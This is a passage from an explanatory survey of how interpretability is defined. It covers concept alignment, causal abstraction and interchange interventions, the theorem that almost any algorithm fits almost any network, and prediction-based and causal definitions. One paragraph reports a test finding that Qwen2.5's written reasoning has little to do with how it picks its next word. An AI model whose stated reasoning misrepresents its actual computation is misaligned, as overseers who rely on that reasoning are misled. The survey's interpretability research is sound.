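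Name transfer is harder in this setting, but Marconato and colleagues say it works as long as not too many factors change at a time. If ten concepts form a causal chain, changing the first one changes all ten variables. A person who knows the order can start with the last concept, which changes only one variable. Changing the next-to-last concept then changes that variable and a new one, and so on. Without knowing the order, the person would have to hold the other concepts fixed, which may be impossible outside a simulator.

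It is unclear how common this case is. Rajendran and colleagues write that in typical applications they do not think of concepts as causal variables connected by a graph, although their framework allows this.

### Concepts without an order

D2 depends on whether h′ is greater than h, so it presupposes that the concept has an order. Many concepts, such as hue, have none. Hue is circular, so 350° and 10° are only 20° apart and both close to pure red, but a single variable that increases from 0° to 360° puts them at opposite ends of its scale. The cosine of the hue avoids this jump, but it isn't monotonic. It falls from 1 to −1 and rises back to 1, so it gives 90° and 270° the same value. Storing the cosine and sine together solves the problem, but the pair is a block, and whether a person can simulate it is again an open question.

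Unordered categories such as shape raise a different difficulty, because a cone is neither greater nor less than a cube. If an analyst fixes an arbitrary order in advance, D2 will reject codes that are just as good as those it accepts. If the analyst chooses the order after seeing the code, any code with a different value for each shape passes. Invertibility, the condition that Bortolotti and colleagues use, seems more suitable for a short list of categories, since a person can learn the code for each one. The scrambled temperature code, by contrast, is confusing because it ignores the natural order of temperatures.

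For a concept with two values, D2 requires only that the two averages differ, so the variable may run in the opposite direction to its label. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a set of "Latin" concepts that translates consistently into "English" ones even though corresponding names have opposite meanings. For example, the Latin word for one matches the English zero. The paper's remedy is to match the concepts with a probe and then swap the Latin labels. The variable satisfies D2 both before and after the swap, so a user has to check the direction when transferring names.

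Factors that lack the kind of order D2 needs are common. One set of rendered images that researchers use to test causal methods has nine factors, and only the three spatial coordinates have this order. Five of the others are angles or hues that run round a full circle, and the sixth is the object's shape.

### Whether alignment is sufficient or necessary

Marconato and colleagues do not claim that alignment is enough for understanding. A person who is distracted, confused or given too much information may misread an explanation even if its concepts are perfectly aligned. The researchers consider how an explanation is presented about as important as its content, but leave interface design to others.

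An aligned explanation can also be wrong about the network. For an after-the-fact extractor, alignment depends on how the extracted variables relate to the person's concepts, while faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation describes what the network does, depends on how those variables relate to M. An extractor could produce an ideal temperature variable for a network that never uses temperature.

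Alignment also does not have to be perfect. Small differences in meaning rarely matter, since people communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean. And alignment has to hold only for what the explanations mention. For example, if a model sorts ripe apples from unripe ones, a user needs its colour variable to behave properly for red apples, but may never see an explanation that involves blue.

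Both concessions are sensible, but they change what the definition can be used for. A variable that fails D2 at a temperature nobody encounters may be understandable in practice. The definition describes an ideal case, and Marconato and colleagues leave users to decide how large a departure from it their application can tolerate.

### How many examples matching takes

Labels from a particular person are expensive, and Marconato and colleagues argue that alignment greatly reduces the number required. Suppose a person has ℓ concepts, each with two values. If M is aligned, one intervention on each concept is enough to find its variable, so the number of examples grows in proportion to ℓ. If M is related to H by some other invertible map, it may take up to 2^ℓ examples, because every combination of concept values could have an unrelated code. For 20 concepts, an aligned M needs about 20 examples,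 while one related by another invertible map may need up to 2^20, which is more than a million.

The larger figure is a worst case. The code (S, S XOR P) is not aligned but is regular. A user who knows that each variable is an XOR of some of the concepts can work out the whole code from ℓ + 1 examples: one baseline, and one change to each concept. The advantage of an aligned representation over a slightly mixed one could be much smaller than the advantage shown here over an arbitrary one.

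In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) study the matching problem without interventions. For each concept, their method fits a regression on all the machine variables, with a penalty that favours using few. It then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the largest total weight. They prove that the number of labelled examples needed grows with the variance of the noise but only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

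The method was tested on representations from an identifiable VAE, among others. The table shows how often the method's linear version paired a concept with the wrong variable.

| Data | 10 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time series | 56% | 20% | 2% |
| Rendered 3D objects | 45% | 0% | 0% |

A variable can be matched to the correct concept without following it closely. On the time series, the method made no matching errors with 10,000 labels, but the matched variables explained only 28% of the variation in their concepts.

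The proof also requires the machine variables to be only weakly correlated. In the simplest case, the correlation between any two must be below 1/14, or about 0.07, whereas size and position have a correlation of 0.64 in the metal-ball photographs. The method did work in tests with stronger correlations than the theorem allows. More importantly for the two-observer model, Fokkema and colleagues assume that the person's concepts are the true causal variables, up to order and an invertible function of each. The result therefore shows how easily a developer can attach names once H and G coincide, an assumption that Marconato and colleagues had set out to drop.

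## Matching the causal relations between human and machine concepts

A person who has matched names to a network's variables may also want to use them to reason about how concepts are related, for example by asking whether a ball would look red if it were hot. If the person answers this by changing the machine's temperature variable and watching its colour variable, the answer depends on how the machine's variables affect each other. Name transfer does not test these effects, because Marconato and colleagues allow changes only to the person's concepts, not to the machine's variables. Causal abstraction adds the requirement that a change must have the same consequences in the machine's causal model as in the person's.

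### When a network implements an algorithm

Most work on causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm that it might be carrying out. A network is already a causal model, since each activation is a function of earlier ones and an experimenter can overwrite any of them. Call the network L and the algorithm A. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general condition as

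τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i)),

for every permitted intervention i on the network. Run gives the values of all the variables, τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω translates an intervention on one into an intervention on the other. The left side intervenes and then translates, while the right side translates and then intervenes.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition, called an exact transformation, does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction (2019) shows this by assigning each variable its own group of network units. The groups don't overlap, some units may belong to none, and τ computes each variable from its group alone.

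Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of symbols, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, then B₂, whether the second does, and then compares the two. In a small network built for the task, two units in the first hidden layer compute

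max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Two units form the group for B₁, which is true when x₁ = x₂. Both units are zero when B₁ is true, and otherwise exactly one is positive.

Researchers test such a claim with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy one group's activations from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. For example, suppose the base is (0, 0, 1, 0), where only the first pair matches and the answer is "no", and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair differs. Copying the activations of the units for B₁ should make the network behave as if both pairs differed and change its answer to "yes".

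Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm produce the same output. According to *PLOT* (2026), a high score supports the proposed match on the tested inputs but does not establish an exact or constructive abstraction. A score of 90% might also reflect either scattered errors or one kind of input on which the match always fails, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for sets of inputs on which the abstraction is fully faithful.

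Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own units. Researchers therefore recode a layer with an invertible map φ, make the swap in the new coordinates, and map back with the inverse of φ. Distributed alignment search learns φ from examples, usually as a rotation. Geiger and colleagues report that, on the matching task, no grouping of a trained network's raw units worked, but rotating a layer was enough to reveal the algorithm.

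### The missing link from temperature to colour

Marconato and colleagues adapt the definition by putting a person's causal model in place of the algorithm. The translation β now runs from the person's concepts to the machine's variables, and it must be block-wise aligned. The machine's model is an aligned causal abstraction of the person's if, for every intervention on the concepts, the two routes round this diagram lead to the same distribution:

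```
do(H := h)  ── person's model ──▶  p(H | do(H := h))
    │                                     │
    β                                     β
    ▼                                     ▼
do(M := m)  ── machine's model ─▶  p(M | do(M := m))
```

In the counterexample, M₁ follows temperature and M₂ follows colour, so both are aligned. The person's model has a link from temperature to colour, but the machine's model has no link from M₁ to M₂.

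Using the numbers from the metal-ball model, let M₂ be 1 if a ball looks red. Heating a ball in the person's model makes it red with probability 0.82, so going right and then down gives M₂ = 1 with the same probability. Going down first turns the intervention into setting M₁ to "hot". If M₁ has no link to M₂, M₂ keeps its usual distribution and equals 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.50.

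| Intervention | Question | Person's model, then β | β, then machine's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the ball | Is M₂ = 1? | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cool the ball | Is M₂ = 1? | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Paint the ball red | Is M₁ "hot"? | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two models agree in the last row because painting doesn't affect temperature in either, so a researcher who tested only painting would miss the fault. A machine model with the link reversed, from colour to temperature, would fail all three rows (the last would be 0.50 against 0.82), even though it could reproduce every correlation in the photographs.

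If somebody heats a real ball, M₂ still changes, because the network receives the new image. The missing link matters when users cannot see how their intervention changes the input and must rely on the machine's model. For example, a concept bottleneck model computes each concept separately from the image, so overwriting "temperature" leaves "colour" unchanged. If that structure counts as the machine's causal model, the bottleneck fails the test whenever one concept affects another, however accurate its labels are. The test is harsh if people only read the concepts, but fair if they use the model to predict what would happen if a concept changed.

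It is unclear whether the wiring does count. Marconato and colleagues take the machine's model as given and suggest that in practice researchers can recover it from data. But M₁ and M₂ would be strongly correlated in the data because hot balls tend to be red, so a causal discovery algorithm might well infer a link between them that the wiring lacks.

The person's model is also hard to obtain. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that researchers typically need a full specification of the high-level model before starting. For a person, this means writing down what they believe about every concept's causes, and some of those beliefs may be wrong. If someone believed that painting a metal ball red warms it, a machine with a correct model of metal would fail the test.

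### Why almost any algorithm fits almost any network

A more basic objection comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The definition of causal abstraction sets no limit on how complicated φ may be. They prove that if φ can be any invertible map on each layer, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, given these assumptions:

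- The possible inputs are countable, as digital images and texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for randomly initialised transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The third can fail in theory, since a language model may have words it can never rank first, but this seems rare in practice. The theorem covers only deterministic algorithms, so it does not directly apply to a model that involves chance, such as the one for painted balls. It also considers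 only swaps of values that some input can produce, which are the swaps researchers use.

The proof constructs φ layer by layer. Because there are only countably many inputs, only countably many activation vectors occur in each layer, although the space of possible vectors is uncountable. This makes it possible to recode the vectors so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole vector. Each layer preserves all the information about the input, so one coordinate is enough to determine the value of any variable in the algorithm.

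A swap then combines coordinates from different runs. Most of these combinations never occur naturally, so the inverse of φ can be defined freely on those. The serial numbers in a combination determine what the algorithm would answer after the same swap, and the inverse sends the combination to an unused activation vector that makes the network give this answer. Each answer has uncountably many such vectors, so there are always enough.

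In the matching task, φ would contain an entry that maps the swap described earlier to an activation that produces "yes". The network would pass even if it had never compared the pairs separately, because φ contains the result of the comparison.

### Passing the test with random networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained increasingly complex maps, from maps that select raw units, to linear maps that rotate or reflect a layer, to nonlinear maps made of invertible neural networks.

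The experiment on the matching task used a small network that was more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the scores for two candidate algorithms fell substantially in the third layer. This drop seems to show where the network stores its intermediate results, but it disappeared with nonlinear maps, which gave close to perfect scores in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

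The language task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of the Pythia language model, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network can solve the task.

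Training did affect how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start, but one- and two-layer maps reached perfect scores only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

None of the maps worked for the algorithm that copies the first symbol of the matching task into a variable, and its score stayed near 50%. The network had not lost the information, since 1,280,000 inputs all produced different activations. A nonlinear map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but could not exceed 55% on the full training set, so it probably had too little capacity. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning the maps as a sign of how contrived they are. That argument fits this algorithm well, but not the others, for which the maps were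 learnable.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative about a network unless we assume something about how networks encode information. They describe a dilemma in which simple maps may miss variables the network uses, while complex maps can find variables it doesn't use.

### Restricting the maps

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps. Some evidence supports this restriction for language models. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, truthfulness, syntax and other tasks, and in 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that encoded a causal variable nonlinearly. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use nonlinear codes. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, scores with linear maps followed the model's ability more closely than scores with nonlinear ones.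 They see this as intuitive support for linearity but cannot justify it formally. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead by connecting causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were too limited for the harder tasks, and adding a further linear map made false pathways more likely. Although the theorem's proof does not work for linear maps, a good score with a linear map is still not enough to show that the network uses the variable.

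*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further and learns no map. It simplifies a network by keeping some units and replacing others, and the translation reads off the units that remain, so it cannot supply the algorithm's answers itself. But this method can describe the network only in terms of individual units, and the network trained on the matching task did not store its variables in individual units.

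Researchers could also object to the unnatural activations that the proof relies on. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, push networks into states that differ measurably from their normal ones. Requiring interventions to stay near normal states would be sensible but would not by itself rule out the proof. If an ordinary input clearly produces "yes", all activations close enough to that input's also produce "yes", and the proof's unused vectors could come from among them.

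### Requiring the match to hold on new inputs

In Sutter and colleagues' main language experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the test sentences used entirely different names, the nonlinear map failed on the randomly initialised model. On the trained model it still scored perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. Testing with new names is probably the best practical test in the study, because it separates the network that learned the task from the one that didn't.

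Testing the map on new names provides evidence about the network rather than a new definition. The map in the theorem covers every possible input, so it would pass with any names. But nobody can learn an arbitrary table of answers from a sample, so if a map learned from a sample works on new names, the network is probably treating them like the old ones.

Geiger and colleagues think that generalisation turns an implementation into an explanation. They accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition, since even a contrived map gives an experimenter full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do next, including after more training, rather than to explain a fixed list of answers. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the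 algorithm with B₁ and B₂, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. They cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

### Fixing what counts as a representation

A third reply restricts which parts of a network may stand for a variable. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions under which an internal state represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. They describe a circuit for the matching task that stores only two values, the final answer and whether the first pair matches. It doesn't store whether the second pair matches, but the second pair matches exactly when the two stored values are equal. The circuit therefore implements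 the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ after an invertible recoding, much as the code (S, S XOR P) contains the position of a ball.

Forcing B₂ to "match" in this circuit means rewiring it so that the final answer copies the first stored value. No single stored value corresponds to B₂. Some readers will feel that the circuit doesn't represent the second pair at all. An independent theory of representation could support them, but Geiger and colleagues point out that it would need more than facts about control, because the rewiring gives perfect control. The condition that a state can be wrong is also difficult to apply. If a network makes a mistake on one input, some more complicated algorithm will reproduce the mistake exactly, and under that algorithm the network has misrepresented nothing. To call the network's output an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm, which fits the network slightly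 less well.

### Whether a map that people can follow escapes the theorem

Marconato and colleagues saw part of the problem two years before the theorem, when they noted that existing definitions of causal abstraction do not require a map that people can simulate. A machine could therefore satisfy such a definition perfectly and still be impossible for its users to understand. Their own definition does require a map people can simulate. The map in the proof amounts to a table with an entry for every input and every swap, which for text is infinite, so the proof does not apply to their definition because nobody could follow that map.

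Requiring that people can anticipate what a map does excludes different maps than requiring that it be linear. A rotation of 512 activations is linear, but no one can anticipate what it will do to them. A change to polar coordinates is nonlinear but can be easy to follow. The two requirements also need different evidence, because linearity is a hypothesis about networks, not people.

In a concept bottleneck model, the network computes its output from the variables that the person reads, so demanding a simple map from these to the person's concepts leaves little room for a false match. With an after-the-fact extractor, the demand covers only the map between the extracted variables and the person's concepts, so somebody could hide the proof's φ inside the extractor. For a deterministic set of concepts, the extracted variables would then equal the person's concepts, and the map between them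 would be the identity, the simplest possible map. Every swap would also give the right output, even though the network might not compute anything like those concepts. To rule this out, the person would have to understand the extractor too, or its developers would have to restrict it to linear maps or test it on new inputs.

A map can be easy to follow but useless. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself under the identity map. Marconato and colleagues avoid this case by requiring one side of their diagram to consist of concepts that the person already understands.

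However, their demand is not yet defined precisely enough for anyone to prove which abstractions it excludes. This hardly matters for a large language model, because the proof's table is far too large for anyone to memorise. But the matching task with four binary symbols has only 16 inputs, so each variable has only 256 combinations of base and source. An engineer could memorise a table that small and still learn nothing about how the network works.

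## Definitions based on what a user can predict or query

The engineer who memorises the table for the matching task can predict the network's output in every case. Some researchers treat that ability as the core of understanding. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) call a system interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately predict its outputs. They compare this to the Turing test, which also judges a system by its behaviour.

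In one example, Donald Duck has lost the manual for a thermostat with a wheel and a numeric display. He turns the wheel to 6, the display drops to 1, and he starts sweating. He infers that turning the wheel up heats the room and lowers the number. He then predicts that position 4 will give medium heat and a comfortable room, and it does. He can use the thermostat without knowing anything about its electronics.

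### Inference equivariance

Barbiero and several of the same colleagues gave the idea a simpler form later in 2025. Let m be the model, h the user's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. *Inference equivariance* holds if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

Running the model and translating its output must give the same answer as translating the input and letting the user reason. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* illustrates this with pictures of digits:

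| Object | X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A 0 in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A 1 in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The user translates X₁ as "one", X₂ as "red" and Y as "even". For the second object, the model outputs 1, which the user translates as "even". The user sees a digit that is neither a one nor red, concludes that it is a zero, and also answers "even". The translated output and the user's own answer match on the other rows too.

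The table has only three of the four possible inputs. For a red 1 the user would answer "not even", but a model that outputs 1 there would still match every row shown. To be certain, somebody has to check every possible input, and with D binary inputs there are 2^D of them. A black-and-white picture of 10 × 10 pixels already needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows. (The paper says this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the usual estimate is about 10⁸⁰, which would take a picture of roughly 17 × 17.)

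The table is shorter if the model first computes K binary concepts C from the picture and then computes its output from C alone. The user then needs only 2^K rows for the second step, or 1,024 for ten concepts. Splitting that step into smaller functions reduces the number further. For example, nine functions of two inputs each can combine ten concepts, and their tables have 9 × 4 = 36 rows in total.

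This saving applies only to the step from concepts to output. The user still has to know that the model assigns concepts as they would, so *Foundations of Interpretable Models* requires a "sound" translation, in which each word still refers to the same objects. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" (one) is not. Checking that the model's "red" covers the same pictures as the user's "red" means checking pictures again, and there are still 2^D of them. Using concepts therefore moves the hard part of the check to the concept predictor, where developers normally rely on a sample of labelled images.

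### Four symmetries

By 2026 the group no longer thought prediction was enough. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, describe it as essential but insufficient, because a user may predict a model's outputs without understanding how it behaves internally. They define an interpretable model by four "symmetries", meaning properties that survive a transformation:

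- **Inference equivariance**, as above.
- **Information invariance:** the model can compress the input into a much smaller set of variables without losing information about the output.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** translating the model's concepts into the user's keeps each concept attached to the same objects.
- **Structural invariance:** the model belongs to a class of functions that this user can reason about.

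The last requirement is the group's answer to the memorised table. Their example is a model whose output is probably 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Its score before conversion to a probability is

α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β.

A student who can reason only about weighted sums cannot represent this. A researcher who can also reason about a function with a bend in it can use αx₁ + αx₂ − 2α · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + β, which matches the model's score on all four inputs. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. The student could memorize the four answers, but that counts only if lookup tables belong to the student's class of functions. Barbiero and colleagues assume that this class is given.

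### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. A developer states what a particular user needs, derives symmetries from those needs, and converts the symmetries into training penalties or restrictions on the network's design. Different premises give a different theory, much as changing Euclid's postulates gives a different geometry.

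Their main version is for a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of scoring how well each word applies, and limited time or computing power. Such a user might judge an object round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and so "small and round" to degree 0.27. Three premises, each with its own symmetry, replace the earlier list of four:

1. The model and the user agree on what each concept means. Any change that raises the user's score for "size" must raise the model's score too.
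2. The output depends only on the shared concepts. A change that leaves all of them alone must leave the output alone.
3. The model combines concepts only in ways the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions may be perfectly well defined, but nobody can use it.

The first symmetry resembles the monotonicity condition in concept alignment, except that Barbiero and colleagues reject a variable that consistently falls as the concept rises.

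Their condition is weaker in another respect, because it doesn't require isolation. In practice they compare pairs of objects and require the model to rank them as the user does. Suppose a variable called "size" is 0 for a small metal ball and 1 for a large one, plus 0.5 if the ball is on the left. The ranking is still right, because every large ball scores above every small one. An output equal to ten times this variable is simple and depends only on "size", so it meets all three requirements. But moving the ball to the left raises the output by 5. Interventional disentanglement would rule this variable out.

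The symmetries lead to usable tests. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and asked three vision-language models to rank them. The rankings often disagreed with the true order, and two of the models could change their answer when the same two pictures swapped places. For the second symmetry, they measured how far the directions that change an output lie outside those that change the concepts, on a scale from 0 (full dependence on the concepts) to 1. When they treated the written reasoning of the language model Qwen2.5 as its concepts, the score was above 0.8, which means that the reasoning a user reads has little to do with how the model picks its next word.

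The study's boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. The evidence comes from small language models trained on children's stories with 623 concepts. A model that predicted words from the concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a "residual" channel for everything the concepts miss closed most of the gap. But switching that channel off in the best design raised perplexity back to about the level of the concepts-only model. The accuracy therefore comes largely from information outside the user's vocabulary. The claim seems too strong to me, at least for a user who wants to understand the accurate model rather than the simpler concepts-only model inside it.

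### What the definition leaves out

The main argument for this approach over the causal ones is that it requires less. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, inference equivariance needs neither a structural causal model nor access to the generative factors. The paper also suggests that inference equivariance might include causal abstraction as a special case, since one can treat an intervention as a kind of inference. The second argument is that this approach is more useful. *The Standard Interpretable Model* does not credit causal abstraction with satisfying any of the paper's three symmetries, because analysing a finished network does not stop it from using other information.

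Both points have some merit. A developer can add a penalty to a training run this week, whereas writing down a person's causal model may take months. Still, the first version of the definition was closer to the causal definitions than later versions were. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, the queries on which user and machine had to agree could include interventions as well as observations. The later definition quantifies only over inputs.

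A definition based on whether a user can predict a model's output leaves out how concepts affect each other. Suppose a model raises an alarm based on the temperature and colour of a metal ball in a photograph. A user who knows the model's rule can predict the alarm for any photograph. To predict what would happen if somebody heated the ball, they also need to know that heating changes its colour, which the rule doesn't include. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* replies to a similar worry by pointing out that the concepts and parameters include all the causes of the output, but these are causes inside the model.

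De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), including Barbiero, treat the omission as a problem in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*. They argue that ordinary concept-based models ignore the real causal mechanisms behind their data, which limits causal reasoning and performance under new conditions. They propose arranging the concepts in the bottleneck according to a causal model of the world.

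### Causal interpretability

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, also start from what a user can ask, but they consider counterfactual questions, such as what the model would have predicted for a given photograph if the person in it had smiled. They call a class of models *causally interpretable* for such a question if any two models in the class that agree on all the observed data also agree on the answer. Otherwise, the user cannot determine from the data which answer is correct.

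Their example is a model that rates faces as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. In the data, 60% of smiling people and 30% of the others have high cheekbones, and smiling is a cause of the difference. One photograph shows a smiling man with high cheekbones. Would the model still rate him attractive if he hadn't smiled? With the smile gone, this depends on whether his cheekbones would still look high. Two causal models fit the data:

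- Separate chance factors decide how cheekbones look with and without a smile. His high cheekbones while smiling reveal nothing about the other case, so the answer is 0.3.
- High cheekbones require a trait that 60% of people have, plus either a smile or a second trait that 50% have. He must have the first trait, so the answer is 0.5.

The rating rule is the same in both cases. A user could predict every output of this model and still not be able to answer the question, because the uncertainty is about faces.

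Hwang and colleagues prove that the answer to a question about changing a feature is determined exactly when the model uses no other feature that the changed one affects. In the metal balls example, heating a ball changes its colour, so the answer to a question about heating is not determined if the model uses colour. It is determined if the model uses only temperature, size and position. Answers to questions about painting a ball are determined for both models. A network that works directly from pixels always fails the criterion, since every factor affects the image. Applying the criterion requires knowing what the changed feature affects, but not the rest of the causal graph.

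It follows that a user can answer fewer questions about a model with more features. Hwang and colleagues tested this on images of coloured digits, each with a bar at the top that depended on the digit. The model that used digit, colour and bar was the most accurate, but estimates of how it would respond to a different digit were poor. Leaving out the bar fixed the estimates but made the model somewhat less accurate. A residual channel avoided this trade-off in the language models, but it would not do so here, because anything computed from the image counts as an effect of the digit.

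The criterion is demanding because it concerns questions about a particular image. Both causal models of the cheekbones would give the same answer, 0.3, to the broader question of how often the model would rate people attractive if nobody smiled. But the criterion is lax in that a model that ignores its input and rates everyone attractive is causally interpretable for every question. The definition also assumes that the labelled features are the true factors, so it cannot detect a variable with the wrong name.

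### Inherent interpretability in language models

A definition from the company Guide Labs keeps a different causal test, in which the interventions are edits to the model or its input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, treat a concept as a pair: a variable that the model computes with, and a "semantic card" that describes it in words. The model's score for a possible next word y is a sum,

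ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever no concept accounts for. A model is *inherently interpretable* if its training procedure ensures five conditions:

1. The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out, with an error of at most ξ.
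3. Training has prepared the model for the states that the intervention creates.
4. Each card accurately describes its variable.
5. The concepts account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction.

For instance, if "sports" contributes 1.2 to the score for "match", removing it should lower the score by 1.2. The third condition addresses a common fault in tests that delete a word. If a network was never trained on inputs with gaps, its output may change because of the gap itself rather than the loss of the word. Madsen and colleagues therefore train their model, Steerling-8B, on text with masked words.

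The second condition is easy for a model of this design to meet. Removing one term from a sum changes the total by exactly that term, so the error is zero for edits at the layer where the sum is taken. In practice, according to *The Standard Interpretable Model*, steering Steerling means inserting concepts into early layers, and the rest of the network then affects the result.

It is also unclear how much a person can do with the explanation. In an analysis that left out unlabelled concepts, Barbiero and colleagues found that Steerling's predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of its roughly 33,000 labelled ones. That is much better than the result for written reasoning, but 500 concepts are still too many to inspect for one word. Cutting the number to 16 made the predictions worse.

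### Correct predictions from the wrong concepts

These definitions give different results in a constructed example. A machine accepts a metal ball if two variables, labelled "large" and "left", are both 1. The label "large" is correct, but the variable labelled "left" is 1 when the ball is either large and on the left or small and on the right.

| Ball | "Large" | "Left" | Machine | User's prediction |
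|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the left | 1 | 1 | Accept | Accept |
| Large, on the right | 1 | 0 | Reject | Reject |
| Small, on the left | 0 | 0 | Reject | Reject |
| Small, on the right | 0 | 1 | Reject | Reject |

A user who thinks the machine accepts large balls on the left predicts every output correctly, even though the variable "left" has the wrong value for every small ball. The error matters when the user changes a variable to see how the output would change. If they take a small ball on the right and set "large" to 1 to see what would happen to a larger ball, the machine accepts it because "left" is wrongly 1, but it would reject a real large ball on the right.

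This case satisfies inference equivariance from input to output, so checking predictions alone does not reveal the fault. It also satisfies most of the Guide Labs conditions. If the machine adds the two variables and accepts a total above 1.5, the explanation predicts the effect of every overwrite on the total exactly, and only the requirement that the card be accurate fails. Madsen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. They classify it as a failure of meaning rather than of causal accuracy.

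The definitions with a condition on meaning catch the error. The machine's "left" applies to different balls from the user's, which violates concept closure. Moving a small ball to the left lowers the variable, which violates the first symmetry of the Standard Interpretable Model. Concept alignment also fails, because changing only a ball's size changes the variable. But all of these checks need somebody to say where the small balls are and compare the answers with the variable, because the machine's outputs are correct for every ball.

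## What it means to intervene on a concept

Causal definitions depend on tests such as changing only a ball's size. Supporters say these tests give the definitions content that correlations lack. Whether the supporters are right depends on what counts as changing a concept, and researchers use "intervention" for at least three different acts.

### Changing the world, the input or the model

Suppose a network has one variable for the temperature of a metal ball, which it reads from the shimmer in the air, and another for the ball's colour. Somebody who wants to "make the ball hotter" has three options:

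| Act | Temperature variable | Colour variable |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the real ball and photograph it again | Rises | Usually moves towards red |
| Add shimmer to the old photograph | Rises | Unchanged |
| Overwrite the temperature variable | Takes the new value | Unchanged, unless the network computes it from the temperature variable |

A heated metal ball glows whether or not the experimenter expects it to. Someone editing a photograph of the ball to make it look hot has to know about the glow and add it by hand. If they add only the heat shimmer, the picture shows a hot ball with its original colour, which isn't what heating the ball would produce.

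Interventional disentanglement concerns changes to the world, although researchers usually make them in a simulator. Interchange interventions overwrite a network's activations. Concept alignment refers to changes in a person's concepts, which are not obviously changes to the world, a simulator or a network's activations.

### When no experiment can refute a model

Even a change to the world is harder to pin down than it looks. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, introduce the problem with a dialogue between two researchers, Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. They are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variances 1 and 2, and covariance 1. He knows that there is no confounder, but not which quantity causes the other. Two models fit his data equally well:

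- A causes B, with B := A + noise of variance 1.
- B causes A, with A := B/2 + noise of variance ½.

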